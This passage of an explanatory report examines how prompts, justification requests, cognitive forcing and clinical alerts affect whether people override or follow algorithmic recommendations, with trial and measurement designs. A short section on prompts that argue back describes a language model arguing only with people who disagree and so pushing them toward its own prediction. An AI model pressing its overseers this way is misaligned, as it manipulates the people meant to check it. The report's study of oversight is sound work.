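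The table cannot show that the form of the request caused the difference, because the jobs are too different. It does show that requiring approval or a reason does not always eliminate overrides. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval, which sounds more demanding than typing a sentence, but they knew a good deal about each case. A Polish counsellor had a few minutes and an average caseload of 234 people. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) finds in *How Context Matters* that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how well Polish caseworkers could oversee the algorithm. Shortening the justification would have addressed only one of these factors.

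The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have defined which data the system used.

### What a one-sided prompt leaves alone

In the used-car experiment, participants made more than two-fifths of their mistakes by following bad advice, so a prompt aimed only at departures would have missed those mistakes.

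A one-sided prompt could also make overreliance worse by discouraging people from checking the model. Suppose looking at a patient's chart would settle whether the model is right. If the doctor plans to adhere to the model's prediction, looking is worth *PL* to her without a prompt, because it prevents an error with probability *P*. With a one-sided prompt, looking is worth only *P*(*L* − *k*), because she has to write a reason if she finds that the model is wrong.

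If a doctor who plans to follow the model would spend ten minutes to avoid an error and thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong, looking at the chart is worth three minutes to her. If she must also spend five minutes writing a reason for departing, looking is worth only one and a half. She would then skip a chart that takes two minutes to read, although she would have read it without the request. A doctor who plans to depart has more reason to look when she must write a reason, because finding that the model is right would save her the writing. The request therefore encourages checking by people who already disagree with the model and discourages it among people who are about to go along with a possible mistake.

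### Spreading the demand evenly

If everyone must write a reason, *k* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the threshold returns to one-half. But this takes much more work in cases like the earlier example, where the person and the model disagreed in 38 of every 100 decisions. The person would have to write 100 reasons instead of 38.

Sampling is cheaper. If the system asks everyone who departs but only a random share *r* of those who adhere, the threshold is

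$$P > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-r)k}{2L}$$

If an organisation questions everyone who departs and a tenth of those who adhere, it removes only a tenth of the bias against departing. It can remove all of the bias by questioning a tenth of all decisions, regardless of whether people adhere or depart, which requires only ten reasons per hundred decisions. But it then no longer collects a reason for every departure, so it learns more slowly what the model lacks.

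Asking everyone to justify their decisions removes the penalty on departures, but it does not by itself give people more reason to check the model, since they have to write something whatever they find. Holding everyone responsible for errors does give them more reason to check. If a mistake carries the same extra penalty whether or not the person followed the model, checking becomes more valuable to both groups and the threshold stays at one-half. The accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described earlier, supports this. A manager can hold people responsible in this way by reviewing errors made by following the model as often as errors made by overriding it.

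Sometimes the people who defer to the model should have to explain why, rather than those who depart from it. In the Singapore mammography study, when consultants saw a cancer that the AI did not, the AI was right only 20% of the time. Asking consultants why they withdrew such a reading after seeing the AI's answer would protect patients better than asking others why they kept theirs. A decide-first system can ask this because it has recorded the original reading.

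### Making people think before they agree

A system can interrupt quick agreement with a prediction instead of asking for a reason. Psychologists call such interruptions *cognitive forcing*. They occur at the moment of decision and push people to analyze the choice rather than act out of habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or consider another diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

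Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but a quarter of the time it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates.

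Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and some of them were also warned when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. A comparison group worked without AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
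|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right, when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong suggestion** | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Given that the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the figures imply that when its suggestion was good, people using the forcing designs were right in about 67% of cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. So forcing seems to have moved people away from bad advice more than from good advice, but good advice was common enough that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

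On these rough figures, forcing would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. Below that rate, it could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one. It is unlikely to help much where the model is nearly always right.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefits of forcing could depend on a participant's *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait chose the best possible replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier task of identifying the carbohydrate source, both groups improved by similar amounts. The people a designer most wants to slow down may therefore gain less from forcing, depending on how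 hard the problem is.

Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on average for trust and preference, although those differences were not statistically clear. Across the experiment, the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between prompts.

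Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Again, the designs were least effective for people low in need for cognition. Another experiment in the same review tested partial solutions, which show some of the AI's working and leave the rest to the user. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. Withholding information to make people think can also make it harder for them to find the error.

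A third result in the review may explain when showing more information helps. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can quickly check a claim that a fracture is visible at a marked spot. A claim that a defendant has a 14% risk of misconduct can't be checked this way, and explaining it may simply make the number more convincing.

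### Adjusting the prompt to a person's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested prompts that vary with how much a user currently trusts the AI, rather than interrupting everyone in the same way. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems. They first answered each one alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

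The analysis covers cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, which is where an error flag would appear. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore gave people a supporting explanation when their trust was 4 or below, and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. The counter-explanation listed one or two reasons the AI might be wrong. At low trust, the supporting explanations reduced rejection of good advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. At high trust, the counter-explanations reduced acceptance of bad advice by 10% to 23%, and people's final decisions became more accurate. Using both worked best.

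Showing the same explanations in every case worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and constant counter-explanations lost much of their benefit, perhaps because people stopped examining them. A ten-second pause after the AI's answer, used only when trust was high, also reduced overreliance. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the answer when trust was low, did little, so a delay seems to help more when people already have the advice to consider.

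These results suggest a less burdensome alternative to asking everyone for reasons, but they come from small groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. They also compare moments of high or low trust. The interventions could have changed how often those moments occurred, so some of the difference may come from which people ended up in each comparison. The approach would also be harder to use in a workplace, where staff rarely learn the right answer straight after each decision and the system would have to keep asking how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately.

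### Prompts that argue back

A conventional prompt shows a message and records the response, but a conversational system can answer the person's reason with another argument, and then answer the reply. If each round takes effort *k*, three rounds raise the threshold three times as much as one. If avoiding an error is worth ten minutes of a doctor's time and each reply takes one minute, the doctor would have to be 65% sure that departing is right to go through all three rounds.

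The arguments can also change her estimate of whether the model is wrong. That is useful if the system argues better when it is right, but a language model can write a plausible case for almost anything. Srinivasan and Thomason had one write a supporting explanation for every possible answer to every question, including the wrong answers. Constant explanations made the doctors less accurate, which shows that such text can mislead professionals even without a debate. If the system argues only with people who disagree with it, it pushes people only toward its own prediction, as does asking only those who disagree for their reasons.

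Counter-explanations could help balance this, with the system giving the best reason to doubt its recommendation when the person agrees quickly and the best reason to accept it when the person objects. This would need testing before anyone relied on it. *AI Watchdog* reports no earlier test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer conversations with an AI, so the results from single decisions may not carry over. In the meantime, a designer can limit the pressure by having the system present its case once, record the person's answer and not argue further.

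## Recognising fatigue and empty reasons

A prompt can make people reconsider only if they read it. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to prompts because too many of them are irrelevant. Hospitals have the longest record of it. For more than two decades, their software has warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses as they enter an order, and many systems ask for a reason before letting the order through. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than a predictive model, but the doctor faces the same choice between changing the order and justifying it.

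### What an override rate can show

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an average override rate of 79.8%, with the inappropriate share ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90%, even after hospitals had cut the number of alerts.

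A 90% override rate might mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that nine warnings in ten are useless, and the rate alone does little to show which. Poly and colleagues reprint results from Nanji and colleagues in which outpatient clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones.

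Sometimes both the alerts and the doctors are at fault. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, choosing types that doctors often overrode. Only 28 alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 of the 382, and reviewers thought 340 of those overrides were justified. In the other 15 cases, doctors overrode relevant alerts, which was more than half of the 28.

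Those doctors were still selective, heeding 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones. The problem was that few alerts were right, and the break-even rule depends on the share that are. In all, the alerts led to 13 good changes and at least eight bad ones. These counts are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded well.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in appropriate responses to alerts, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and only three of the 22 systematic reviews they looked at reported whether responses were appropriate. They also suggest a quicker check, which is to compare how often people override different types of alert. People who have stopped reading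 alerts should override every type about equally often, so large differences between types are evidence against fatigue.

The same reasoning applies to differences between patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings about patients who had taken such a drug before, but 4% of the rest. These clinicians were evidently not dismissing warnings at random, whether or not earlier use was a good reason to go ahead.

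### What the reasons look like

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared the reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug-interaction alerts with what they did next. The study covered 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many false alarms had already been removed. The researchers drew eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 158 of these 496 overrides inappropriate, often because the two drugs together could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. Only 18 of the 496 (3.6%) came with a free-text explanation.

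| Recorded reason | Share of overrides | What the patients' charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| **Will monitor as recommended** | 43.9% | Clinician did so in 43 of 121 cases |
| **Will adjust dose as recommended** | 16.9% | Clinician did so in 21 of 35 cases |
| **Patient has already tolerated combination** | 15.7% | Enough time had passed to tell in 63 of 78 cases |
| **Other, with no explanation** | 16.1% | A possible reason existed in 70 of 80 cases |

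For the first two reasons, the researchers checked only overrides that they had initially judged appropriate. The most common reason was a promise that clinicians kept about a third of the time. Across all reasons, the charts supported 214 of the 338 overrides initially judged appropriate. Counting only those 214 as sound lowers the share of sound overrides from 68% to 43%.

The overrides with no reason entered were more justified than they looked. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had previously received prescriptions for both drugs together. A manager who scored clinicians on how fully they completed the reason field would have marked them down for many of these overrides, but passed most of the ones where they promised to do something and didn't do it.

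The same two promises topped the list at a hospital in Medina, where *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. "Will monitor" is a poor menu option because it describes a plan rather than a fact about the patient, and choosing it takes no effort. A better design would order the blood test when a doctor chose that option. The American system let clinicians order a test at that point but did not require it.

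Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh seldom gave an informative reason for overriding medication alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. Doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert. They typed something in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

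Even so, two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. For most alerts, doctors had little to explain. Nearly 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose could set off several at once. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts each on average.

Doctors made their worst overrides on alerts that they took more seriously. They overrode only 49% of "new drug allergy" alerts, but the pharmacists approved of just 16 of the 37 such overrides in their sample. A hospital that reviewed its most frequently overridden alerts first would have reached this type almost last.

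Free-text reasons can be useful. The outpatient antibiotic prompt changed prescribing while it was in place, but it covered only a few diagnoses, and colleagues could read what the doctor wrote. Doctors who have to explain every duplicate tablet, with no particular reader for the explanation, soon learn that the system accepts any character.

### Why attention falls

Fatigue has two common explanations, and they call for different remedies. People may have too many prompts to sort through, in which case a designer should remove the uninformative ones. Or they may get used to a prompt after seeing it many times, in which case changing its appearance might help.

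In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians around New York City. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 30% of reminders with one per visit would accept 21% with two and about 15% with three. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect.

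For six newly introduced reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which acceptance fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a trial. The New York results compare clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, so some of the pattern may reflect differences in their patients. The results still suggest removing repeats before redesigning the window, since repeats made up more than a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received.

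### A prompt that was too hard to pass

A trial in Philadelphia showed that making an alert harder to dismiss, an obvious response to fatigue, can be dangerous. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom and colleagues, who published the trial in 2010, tested a "nearly hard stop" for this combination. It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a "deliberately inconvenient" method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual procedure, which relied on a pharmacist.

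The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 111 of 194 alerts with the nearly hard stop succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the comparison group (13.5%). After about six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed, and the hospitals returned to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

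At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway. The nearly hard stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more and caused four known delays. The benefit might have outweighed the harm if enough of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial's main measure could not show this because it counted a dropped order as a success even when the patient needed the drug.

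The review board had at first rejected the trial because it was so confident in the nearly hard stop that it thought it unethical to give some patients only the usual procedure.

Reports of such harm are uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia delays, it mentions a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. But researchers seldom look for harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured any clinical outcome.

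### Signs to monitor

The log of a prompt can reveal most of these failures early, if someone looks at more than the override rate.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **People respond faster than they could read the message** | They dismiss the prompt by reflex | Shorten the message and remove flags that are rarely right |
| **One default or repeated reason dominates** | People choose whatever closes the window soonest | Offer checkable facts, and stop asking if nobody uses the answers |
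| **Overrides rise late in a shift or after many prompts** | People are tired or overloaded | Remove repeats, limit the number and postpone prompts that can wait |
| **Data entry shifts towards values that avoid the prompt** | People are working around a bad flag or a missing option | Fix the flag or add the option |
| **Decisions take longer or people abandon them** | The prompt is too hard to pass | Allow an immediate override in urgent cases and review it afterwards |
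| **Overrides of one prompt suddenly jump** | The model, its data or a local policy has changed | Find the change before retraining staff |

A short response time is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove failure. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 alerts a month took staff about 71 hours, or five seconds each. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), clinicians typically spent seven seconds on an alert about sinus infections, yet the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Seven seconds is enough to read a familiar message and accept a good suggestion. It is more worrying if people spend the same few seconds on correct and incorrect flags and override both equally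 often.

Reasons need to be checked occasionally against what happened next, as was done with the Boston charts. Reading 20 cases with the most common reason would quickly show whether people did what they promised or, if the reason states a fact, whether it was true.

Comparing override rates by hour can mislead because the cases differ too. A night doctor may see sicker patients, for whom more overrides are justified. It is fairer to compare similar cases, ideally ones where the algorithm's flag later proved right. If doctors override 30% of these correct flags in the morning and 60% at the end of a shift, a different mix of patients is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

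Workarounds are hard to see because the log records them as compliance. Some doctors in Seoul cancelled an order after an alert and re-entered it later, so Park and colleagues counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override. Of the 182 sampled alerts that looked heeded in the log, at least 155 had been overridden. The ten-minute window in the Philadelphia trial would have missed any order that a doctor re-entered after those ten minutes. An analyst can catch changes in the data themselves by comparing what people enter with a later record, as the INSPIRE researchers did with final diagnoses.

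Delay needs a separate measure, running from the first attempt at a decision to the moment the decision takes effect. It should include orders that people abandoned, since the patients those orders were for may have waited longest.

A sudden jump in overrides usually calls for a conversation with the people who see the prompt. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe a jump at the Mayo Clinic in April 2023, when staff at one site began overriding far more alerts about whether infected patients were in the right kind of isolation. Technicians found no error in the alert's logic, but interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19, which had changed the rules on the wards. Training staff to take the alert seriously would not have addressed these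 causes.

### Reducing the number of prompts

At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, so those are the ones to look at first. The alert that produced the most overrides asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications whenever they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Doctors took no action on 99% of these alerts. Some of the other alerts existed to satisfy regulators, so the hospital could not simply delete them.

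Removing an alert can show whether it affected prescribing. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital, 55% of whom admitted that they sometimes dismissed alerts unread. The hospital then removed two types of alert, which had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One only labelled a drug "powerful", and prescriptions for such drugs did not increase after its removal. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions of seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by half a percentage point after its removal, so this alert, which had interrupted doctors 2,500 times a month, may have had a small effect. The study did not test whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

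Moving a prompt can work better than removing it. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that people open a chart with a specific goal, so an alert about something else gets in the way. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) reports that a US health system moved an HIV-screening alert to when clinicians were ordering laboratory tests. The alert then appeared 87% less often, while monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. The same health system stopped an administrative alert from reappearing within four hours, so that it appeared 86% less often without reducing compliance.

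Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports a broader clean-up at Valley Children's Healthcare, where many alerts had appeared for the wrong person or repeated what staff already knew. The hospital cut alert volume by about half and nearly tripled the alerts' informational value. Like the Japanese and HIV-screening results, these figures come from a before-and-after comparison at one organisation, so other events could have contributed to them.

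Stronger evidence comes from nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer of those combinations (interval 5% to 18%). But four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the reduction may come from adding high-risk alerts rather than removing low-risk ones.

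Predictive models can reduce the number of alerts much further than hand-written rules. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. Its alerts were five times more relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If that last figure is a rate per alert, as it appears to be, the total number of changed prescriptions fell by about 92%. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but some could have prevented harm, so a hospital that cuts its alerts this sharply should also count the errors that no longer trigger one.

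## Testing whether a prompt improves decisions

A prompt can make people's final decisions more accurate without improving their judgement, as the used-car experiment showed, so accuracy alone is not a sufficient test. Suppose a model makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 800. Without a prompt, people override 160 of the 800 right recommendations and 100 of the 200 wrong ones, so they make 740 right decisions. The organisation then tries two prompts.

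| | Wrong overrides | Right overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | 160 | 100 | 38% | 740 |
| **Prompt A** | 80 | 50 | 38% | 770 |
| **Prompt B** | 80 | 95 | 54% | 815 |
| **Model alone** | 0 | 0 | – | 800 |

Prompt A halves right and wrong overrides alike, so those that remain are no more likely to be right than before. With Prompt B, people drop half of their wrong overrides and keep nearly all the right ones. People and the model together beat the model alone only with Prompt B. A manager who chose the prompt that left fewer overrides would wrongly pick Prompt A, which leaves 130, over Prompt B, which leaves 175.

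An analyst who knows the right answers can separate the two effects. If people dropped overrides at random, the expected number of right decisions would be

$$\text{number before} + \text{share of overrides dropped} \times (\text{model alone} - \text{number before})$$

Under Prompt B, people dropped 85 of 260 overrides, or about a third. Dropping that many at random would have raised the number of right decisions from 740 to about 760. People got another 55 right because they were better than chance at choosing which overrides to drop. For Prompt A, the formula gives exactly the observed total of 770, so better judgment isn't needed to explain the gain.

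Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its recommendations at random are right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy to 60%. People given the first kind follow 30% of the recommendations and correct all of the model's errors, while people given the second follow 90% and correct none. The two groups are equally accurate, but the consequences would be very different if the model's errors were the dangerous ones.

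### Testing for a selective effect

A prompt can reduce "all departures alike" by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. Prompt A halves both kinds of override, but wrong overrides fall by 10 percentage points (from 20% to 10% of the model's right recommendations) and right overrides by 25 points (from 50% to 25% of its wrong ones). The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues has the opposite pattern. Between the plainest display and the fullest one, wrong overrides fell by 9.6 points and right overrides by 8.4, which is almost uniform, but the proportional falls were 30% and 19%, which hints at slight selectivity. A trial plan should choose one measure in advance. The proportional one suits prompts better because it compares the shares of wrong and right departures that people give up, which are the *a* and *b* of the break-even rule.

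A prompt has a selective effect if it changes responses to right and wrong advice differently, so a trial has to test that difference directly. In the same experiment, written explanations clearly raised the rate at which participants followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they caught wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the effect on adherence differed between right and wrong advice and found no good evidence that it did. The two separate results therefore don't show that explanations helped with right advice without doing harm with wrong advice.

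A request for reasons passed such a test in an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). In the experiment, 129 students on a data science course each received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. About half the students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The others only clicked to accept or reject.

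| | Clicked only | Wrote a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted flawed suggestions** | 65% | 41% |
| **Accepted sound suggestions** | 81% | 86% |

The effect on flawed suggestions clearly differed from the effect on sound ones. This is some of the best evidence that asking for reasons can make people more discerning. But the students had to justify agreement as well as disagreement, so the result doesn't show what happens when people have to explain only their departures from the model.

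The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all suggestions are flawed. If one in ten were, the 24-point fall would prevent 2.4 mistakes per hundred suggestions. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons typically spent about 22 seconds longer on each suggestion. At that rate, preventing one mistake would take roughly 15 extra minutes. That is little time to spend preventing a fabricated reference in a published paper, but a lot for a badly placed paragraph.

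### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Counting right and wrong overrides means judging people by outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does the same by using a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this treats all mistakes alike. Someone who wrongly follows the model when the evidence is nearly balanced makes a much smaller error of judgment than someone who does so when the evidence clearly favors the other choice.

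They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often each kind of evidence goes with a right answer, and chooses between the person's own first answer and the model's. The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of always following the person and always following the model.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while siding with the model as often as the real people did.
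- The last score is what the real people achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose people's first answers differ from the model's only in the 260 overrides. In 100 of these, people have a relevant outside fact and are right 95 times. In the other 160, they have no such fact and are right 5 times. The ideal decision-maker would keep the first 100 overrides and drop the rest, making 890 right decisions. The baseline is the model's score of 800.

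| | Right decisions | Best possible with as many overrides | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | 740 | 740 | 150 | 0 |
| **Prompt A** | 770 | 862 | 28 | 92 |
| **Prompt B** | 815 | 820 | 70 | 5 |

Without a prompt, people in this version never switch, so they cannot switch in the wrong cases, and the whole loss counts as reliance loss. Under Prompt A, they switch about as often as they should but often in the wrong cases, so they need help recognising when the model fails. Under Prompt B, they switch in the right cases but not often enough. A firmer version of Prompt B might therefore help, whereas a firmer version of Prompt A would cost people more of their good overrides. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 90 decisions, so that they can compare different experiments.)

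Applying the method to an experiment with law-school admission questions showed that most of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but correcting how often they followed it would have gained little.

In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the model was so much better than they were that even the ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on the model. Before running a trial, an organisation should compare the ideal decision-maker's score with the model's own. If the gap is small, no prompt can show much benefit from human judgment.

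The weak point of this method is estimating the benchmark. If an analyst treats every case as unique, the ideal decision-maker has perfect hindsight and makes 900 right decisions in the example, missing only the 100 cases that both the person and the model get wrong. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the result on data they had set aside.

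### The trial arms

These measures show whether a prompt improved people's judgment but not which part of the prompt was responsible. For that, a trial needs five arms:

1. no prompt, with the model running silently so that analysts know what it would have recommended
2. an error flag only
3. a reason request only
4. an error flag and a reason request
5. a delay or a click that takes as long as the reason request but asks nothing

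Staff in every arm should receive the same training and feedback, which the antibiotic trials gave more of to the hospitals with the prompt.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| **Delay and no prompt** | The effect of being slowed down |
| **Flag and no prompt** | The effect of learning that the model disagrees, plus a short interruption |
| **Reason request and delay** | The effect of having to give a reason, beyond the time it takes |
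| **Both and flag only** | What the reason request adds to a flag |
| **Both and reason request only** | What the flag adds to a reason request |

The delay must not reveal whether a person's decision differs from the model's recommendation. If people decide first and the delay appears only when the two differ, they will soon learn to treat it as an error flag. The same applies to a request for reasons without a flag. In a decide-first system, both should therefore appear on a random sample of decisions, whatever the model predicts. If everyone sees the recommendation before deciding, the delay reveals nothing new, so this problem doesn't arise.

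Tao and colleagues had no such control and acknowledge that extra time and effort could explain their result. Being asked for a reason may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. The researchers propose adding a group that spends as long writing something that involves no evaluation. Their data suggest that extra clicks alone have little effect. Of the students who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so, compared with 31% of those who had to click on each one separately and 16% of those who wrote reasons.

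People can think during a delay, so it isn't an inert placebo. If the delay works as well as the reason request, the organisation can use the delay and spare its staff the writing. If the request works better, that could be because staff have to think of a reason or because they expect a colleague to read it. Adding an arm in which nobody reads the reasons would separate these two explanations.

A trial that tests only a combination of interventions can miss the benefit of one of them. *AI Watchdog* tested warnings about AI conversations designed to steer people's choices. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without a warning, 53.7% with a warning at the relevant moment, and 63.0% with both the warning and a cognitive forcing step. Only the warning alone clearly differed from no warning, so a trial of just the combination would have given little reason to think that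 the warning was useful. The two warning conditions did not clearly differ from each other, so the extra step may not have done any harm.

A trial with five arms needs many cases, mainly because correct overrides are rare. Suppose people normally catch 50% of the model's errors, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a prompt that reduces this to 40%. Each arm then needs about 385 cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, that means over 1,900 cases per arm and nearly 10,000 in total. The total is higher if some people are much better than others, because each person's decisions then resemble one another. Even with 240 participants and 3,840 decisions, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of 3.7 points or more, so they could easily have missed Prompt A's 3-point gain. A small organisation would do better with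 three large arms (no prompt, the prompt it wants to use, and an equal delay) than with five small ones.

### What to record

For each case, the log should contain the person's first decision if they made one, the model's prediction, the final decision and, once known, the right answer. An analyst can then count good reversals, where the person switched from a wrong decision to the model's right one, and bad reversals, where the person switched from a right decision to the model's wrong one, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* does. If people see the prediction before deciding, the analyst has to compare right and wrong overrides between the arms instead.

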